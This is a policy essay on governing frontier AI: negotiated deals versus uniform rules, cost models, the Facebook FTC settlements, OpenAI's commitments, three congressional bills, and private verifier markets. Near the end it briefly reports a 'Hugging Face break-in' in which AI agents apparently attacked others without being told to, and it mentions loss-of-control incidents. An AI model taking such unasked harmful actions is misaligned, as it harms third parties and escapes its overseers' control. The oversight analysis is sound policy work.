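Mashaw and Harfst give another reason to want a binding rule for this kind of technology. An airbag mostly protects the people who paid for it, while automatic braking for pedestrians protects people who paid nothing. Buyers will therefore tend to spend too little on automatic braking, and as more cars have it, the remaining buyers have even less reason to pay for it. An AI company's safeguards against misuse are more like automatic braking, because they mainly protect people who are not its customers, and the customers may find them annoying. A deal with one developer doesn't stop a competitor from spending less on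 safeguards.

Companies can also be worse off when the federal government avoids binding rules. In 2016 NHTSA chose non-binding guidelines for self-driving cars, and carmakers complained about what one trade group called a "patchwork" of state laws. Fifteen states had proposed such laws within a year. A federal safety standard overrides state standards that differ from it, but a guideline doesn't. Frontier developers have a similar problem, since a testing agreement with CAISI does little to exempt them from the laws of California and New York.

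### Bargaining over everyone's terms

Companies bargained hard over the braking rule, as Yadin would expect. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists petitions from the trade association, Toyota, Volkswagen and Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus, a very small manufacturer. NHTSA also considered a letter from Hyundai, and it granted some of the requests but left the rule largely unchanged.

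This differs from private bargaining mainly because outsiders can follow it. Anyone can read what Toyota asked for and how the agency replied, and a small company could petition on the same terms as a large one. Mashaw and Harfst note that negotiations over voluntary principles tend to exclude everyone but the agency and the industry. Safety campaigners can still object to the proposed delay of the braking rule, but they had no such opportunity when phone calls from the AI industry stopped the first draft of the June 2026 executive order.

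Deals and rules also give companies different incentives. If Toyota wins a later deadline in a general rule, Volkswagen gets it as well, so Toyota gains little over its competitors. A company that negotiates its own terms can get something its competitors don't have. But under a general rule, the whole industry may want the same concession and push for it together.

Yadin's Meta example shows that when a government catches one company breaking the law, it can demand far more from that company in a settlement than a whole industry would accept in a general rule. California might have the same advantage if it settles its suit against OpenAI. But Meta's settlement did not require its competitors to set up privacy committees. Negotiation is part of all regulation, as Yadin says, but it matters a great deal who can watch it and whom the result binds.

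### Kaplow's rules and standards

Economists and lawyers often discuss a similar-sounding choice, between rules and standards. In this debate, the content of a rule is decided before people act, and the content of a standard is decided afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a rule usually takes more effort to create than a standard, since someone has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard usually takes more effort to use, since each person has to guess what it requires and each judge has to work out the answer again. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out more easily what it requires. Kaplow treats when the answer is worked out as a separate question from how detailed a law is,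 since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards concerns when the law gets its content, whereas deals and uniform rules differ in whom their terms apply to. Both deals and uniform requirements can contain precise rules or vague standards.

| | Content settled in advance | Content settled later |
|---|---|---|
| Same terms for every covered company | SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks |
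| Terms for one company | OpenAI's duty to give California advance notice of certain changes | Anthropic's 2024 agreement to give CAISI access to "major new models" |

Some complaints about deals are really about vague wording. A developer that can't tell which models a deal counts as "major" would have the same trouble if a statute used the word.

Kaplow's reasoning about costs still applies to deals. A deal resembles a standard because the parties pay to work out its content each time. A uniform rule costs more at the start and less afterwards, so the choice depends partly on how often the same situation comes up.

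### How many negotiations pay for a rule?

Suppose a rule costs R to make and each negotiation costs d. After n negotiations, deals have cost n × d, so the rule is cheaper once n exceeds R/d. With invented figures of $30 million for the rule and $1.5 million for each negotiation, the two approaches cost the same at 20 negotiations. If five companies each release two models a year, and every model needs its own negotiation, the government reaches that number in two years. If only one model a year needs a negotiation, it takes 20 years.

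A standing agreement lowers d, because the parties only have to settle the details for each new model. Officials also have to spend something to apply a rule to each model, and both rules and deals can turn out badly. The table adds these costs one at a time, again with invented figures.

| Costs included | Calculation in millions of dollars | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule and negotiating the deals | 30 ÷ 1.5 | 20 models |
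| Also $0.5 million to apply the rule to each model | 30 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) | 30 models |
| Also a 25% chance of a bad rule that does $40 million of harm | (30 + 10) ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) | 40 models |
| Also a 5% chance that any one deal is bad and does $10 million of harm | (30 + 10) ÷ (2 − 0.5) | About 27 models |

A bad rule does more harm than a bad deal because it affects every frontier AI developer and is hard to change. But each new deal is another chance to make a mistake, and if the deals are secret, officials may repeat the same mistake for years before anyone notices.

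Delay changes the result again. Suppose the rule takes two years to write, and the public suffers $30 million of harm in each year without any oversight. At ten models a year, the costs over ten years would be:

- $200 million if the government relies on deals throughout
- $140 million if it does nothing for two years and then applies the rule
- $120 million if it uses deals for two years and then applies the rule

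With these figures, the cheapest policy is to negotiate while writing the rule and then stop negotiating.

Whether a deal works better depends heavily on how long the rule lasts. The rule cost $40 million to make, including the expected harm from a bad rule, and it saves $15 million a year compared with deals. If it lasts three years, it saves $45 million, slightly more than it cost. If new technology makes it obsolete after two, it saves only $30 million, and the government would have done better to keep negotiating deals.

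People who favour deals for frontier AI are in effect assuming that any rule would quickly go out of date. That assumption is reasonable for a rule that fixes a computing threshold or names the tests a company must run, but much less so for a rule about procedure. How long a review may take and how a company can appeal have little to do with how the next model works.

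## How can law constrain negotiated agreements?

A legislature can let officials keep negotiating with frontier developers and still control how they do it. It can require officials to publish the terms, name the law they rely on, take comments on a standard agreement and offer that agreement to every developer that qualifies. These requirements wouldn't expose a classified test. Past deals with Facebook and OpenAI suggest that an agreement also needs an independent inspector, since a court can't enforce a promise if nobody discovers that the company broke it. Three proposals in Congress would provide inspectors, but they differ on whether the inspectors should work for the government.

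### Four controls, applied to AI testing

For deals made outside a crisis, Davidoff Solomon and Zaring propose that officials publish the contract, take their time, have legal authority for what they do, and treat similar companies alike. They call these "soft principles" and accept that perhaps no court or statute currently requires them. Each could become a fairly specific duty for CAISI.

The first duty would be to publish one standard testing agreement, with a short schedule for each company listing any departures from it. This would fill most of the gaps in what the government has announced about its agreements. Publishing the separate White House review framework would also help. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a good deal to the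 UK AI Security Institute.

Freedom of information law is a weaker tool. Most of the White House is exempt from it, so Davidoff Solomon and Zaring suggest running deals with individual companies through an office that the law covers, such as the Office of Management and Budget. The law does cover CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, but agencies can withhold a company's confidential business information. A legal duty to publish the deals would work better than relying on people to request them.

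The second duty, on legal authority, comes from a 1952 case. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills because of a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. The main opinion held that such a power must come from Congress or the Constitution. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring wanted deals to meet that test, but they also wanted judges to accept any reasonable reading of a statute by officials. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute allows, which makes the test stricter than Davidoff Solomon and Zaring proposed.

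The law could require agencies to name the statute that authorizes each AI testing agreement and to explain, in every order restricting a model, how the cited law applies. The Commerce Department would then have had to explain on the first day how Anthropic's Fable 5 was related to military intelligence. Congress could also forbid officials to use unrelated powers, such as a purchasing ban, against a company that declines a voluntary test.

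Delay is the hardest control to reconcile with fast-moving technology. The usual duty to take public comments doesn't cover contracts or military functions, so Congress would have to add the requirement. A comment period would best apply to the standard agreement. CAISI could take comments on the text for, say, 45 days and then sign up each new developer in an afternoon. In an emergency, officials could depart from the text immediately, but the departure would lapse after 30 days unless they published their reasons. That rule would not have required reasons for the Fable 5 controls, which lasted 18 days. A shorter limit would cover more cases but might force officials to give reasons before they understood the danger.

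Under equal treatment, any developer whose model met published criteria could have the standard terms. If CAISI gave Google a 14-day limit on testing, it would have to offer xAI the same, much as trade treaties often require a country to extend a tariff cut to all its partners. Because its budget is small, CAISI would also need to publish an order of priority. Officials could still treat a more dangerous model more strictly, but they would have to record the reason when they made the decision.

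While testing is voluntary, companies may refuse to sign if the terms become less comfortable. But OpenAI accepted a public memorandum with California when it wanted something from the state, which suggests companies will accept publicity if they get enough in return. If they won't, that is a reason to make the tests compulsory.

It is less clear who would enforce the controls. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may accept a bad deal rather than sue, even if it has a strong case. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring therefore favour letting more people sue. They cite a 2017 case in which a court let Washington State challenge President Trump's travel ban, partly because the ban harmed the state's universities. On the same reasoning, a court might hear a suit from a customer who had lost access to a model, or from a start-up that officials had left out.

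They also think a court could intervene on constitutional grounds, because a deal can take away a company's property without a hearing. American judges usually decide how much process someone is owed by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake (and how far more procedure would reduce it), and the burden on the government. Anthropic would have had a decent case in June if, as a source close to it said, officials gave it no details of the flaw. Sending the company a technical description first would have taken a few hours and put little burden on the government, unless the description would have revealed an intelligence source.

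### What classified testing would still hide

Under published terms, the government could still withhold the test questions, working attacks, detailed answers about weapons, and anything it knows about a particular adversary. It could publish the name of the model, the dates of access, the subjects it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the company fixed any serious problem. It would have to delay publishing some of this until the problem was fixed, since announcing an unfixed flaw encourages people to look for it.

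Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whether a test was any good. Equal treatment would be especially hard to check, because a developer can't complain that officials held it to a stricter standard than a competitor unless it knows the competitor's score. Somebody with a security clearance would have to compare the files. An inspector general (an official who audits a department from inside it) could do this each year and publish a yes-or-no answer on whether CAISI had used the same threshold for everyone. The public would then have to trust the inspector general instead of the people who ran the tests.

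### Two settlements with Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has made two privacy settlements with Facebook, and the first went badly. In that settlement, made in 2012, Facebook resolved charges that it had misled users about who could see their information. The company agreed to run a privacy programme and to have an outside firm assess the programme every two years for 20 years.

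The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments and reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. Yet during that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed the data of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. PwC did its work on schedule and the agency received the report, but the public learned about the problem from journalists in 2018.

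The FTC then accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and to accept a stricter order for another 20 years. Yadin's essay in The Regulatory Review lists its product reviews, security programme and board committee. Several other terms addressed what had gone wrong the first time:

- The assessor must collect its own evidence and not rely mainly on what management says, and the FTC must approve the choice of assessor.
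- Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and a false certificate can lead to civil or criminal penalties.
- The company must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it.

This monitor was more useful. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the assessor had found significant gaps in the programme, and alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the order. It proposed to bar the company, by then renamed Meta, from profiting from the data of under-18s, and to block new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied. Meta disputed the allegations and went to court to stop the proceedings. The FTC does not appear to have imposed the changes.

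An AI agreement could copy the second order's rules on evidence and personal certification almost word for word. It should also specify in advance what happens after a bad report, which the Facebook order left for the parties to dispute later. For example, a developer could agree not to release a model until the assessor confirmed that the problem was fixed. The PwC episode is a warning for the AI companies now hiring auditors under the White House accord, because an auditor who mostly reads the company's own documents may miss problems.

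### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

To restructure in October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware's has a similar role in the state where OpenAI is incorporated. Both obtained commitments from the company, and those commitments overlap heavily.

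OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and its chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it significantly changes these arrangements.

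On paper, the undertakings are stronger than the Facebook order in one respect, because a committee of OpenAI's own parent can stop a product. But they don't appear to provide for an outside assessor, so the attorneys general have to rely on notices from the company and on their own investigations.

Very little is publicly known about compliance, as the campaigners at Not For Private Gain have complained. It is unclear whether the committee played any part when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The power to stop releases was also poorly suited to the Hugging Face break-in, which mostly involved a model that was never meant for release. California could still go to court over the memorandum, but it would first need evidence of what the committee and the directors had done, and the undertakings alone produce little of it.

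### Three proposals in Congress

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress on December 4, 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

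| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Fixed by statute | Classes of developer, and what each class must publish, report and have checked (July version) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Safety frameworks, incident reports, evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harms |
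| Left to the agency | Minimum contents of frameworks, and the licensing of private verifiers (July version) | The evaluation regime | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and levels of human oversight |
| Who may inspect | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Who can block a release | The government, which under a June draft had to ask a court | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |

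The FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most freedom, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July version from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with "narrow" power to make rules after public comment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. This is close to what the controls on delay and legal authority would require.

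According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the July version sorted developers into three classes. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. A "very large" developer, with $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures, would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. Only about five companies would qualify as very large.

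These thresholds would cover a well-funded start-up sooner than California's revenue test would. Under California's test, a company that had spent billions but had no revenue would be exempt from the duties for large developers.

The July bill's definition of a critical safety incident also looks better than California's. The summary lists "loss of control" without requiring death or injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, depending on how the full text defines the term.

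Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on private organisations to verify models. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does. That is partly right, although a statutory licence would at least rest on a legal standard. The senator had welcomed independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published in September, where he argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. The MONITOR Act would move a practice that began as bespoke deals with embedded assessors towards a uniform rule.

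The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

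Those powers give officials a lot of discretion. If CAISI approved a different growth limit for each company, a uniform statute would produce bespoke deals, and the controls on publication and equal treatment would matter as much as they do now. The sponsors seem aware of this danger. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process for companies and limits the emergency power to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

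A bigger problem is that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the law passed, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the Secretary could halt a model before the standards for judging it took effect in about mid-2028. Such an order would have a firmer legal basis than the Fable 5 letter, but a company might experience it similarly.

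In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked it not to override strong state laws. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these requests.

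All three depend on someone knowing how to test for the relevant dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the evaluations and outside audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on methods that "do not yet exist". The objection is fairer for loss of control than for hacking, but a law can require audits for either risk long before anyone can do them well.

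### Buying regulation from a licensed supplier

Supporters of private oversight argue that because there are too few tests, several organisations should compete to invent them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, uses this argument to support licensing verifiers rather than funding CAISI to run the tests.

An older and more general version of this idea is the "regulatory markets" proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete on cost and quality, while the government measured results and revoked the licences of those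 that failed. English legal services already work a little like this, with a public board supervising the separate bodies that regulate solicitors and barristers.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a limited version of this approach. A verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and could change its methods as the science improved. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

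The main objection is a race to the bottom. A company that chooses and pays its own overseer has a reason to choose a lenient one, and the overseers know it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks selected and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many of those securities that later collapsed.

The market for AI verifiers could be even worse because it would have so few customers. Suppose five developers had to hire verifiers and three verifiers shared the work. A verifier with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income if it gave one of them a failing assessment and that client switched to another verifier.

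Hadfield answers that the government would watch outcomes and could revoke a verifier's licence. This works when failures are frequent enough to count, as car accidents are, but it works badly for catastrophes, because a careless verifier might have a perfect record until one happens. The government would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' methods too, which requires much of the expertise that private oversight was supposed to supply. It would help if the government assigned verifiers to companies and paid the verifiers from a common fund. Companies then couldn't shop for a lenient verifier, though verifiers would also have less reason to compete.

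### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking damages for harm) when customers misused their models. Developers that chose not to seek certification would remain under existing law.

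Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which method of oversight works best. Ball therefore proposes that the government authorise several private bodies and let them compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly. The scheme's legal protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, because Ball designed the scheme mainly for physical harm and property loss.

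This system could also produce a race to the bottom, with a larger reward for the company that finds a lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against that. A more basic objection is that the incentive would leave victims to bear their own losses. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to recover anything from the developer, however poor the developer's safeguards had been, and the criminal would probably have no money. The bargain also depends on developers fearing such lawsuits. A company that expected to win them would gain little from certification, and the most reckless company could stay out. The *Washington Examiner* article accepts voluntary certification for everyday dangers such as unreliable business software, but not for catastrophic ones.

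Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers. It would probably not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer had told the agents to attack anyone. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is aimed at that kind of harm, so Congress could in principle adopt both. A certified developer would then be protected from claims over what its customers did, but would still be liable for what its models did unasked.
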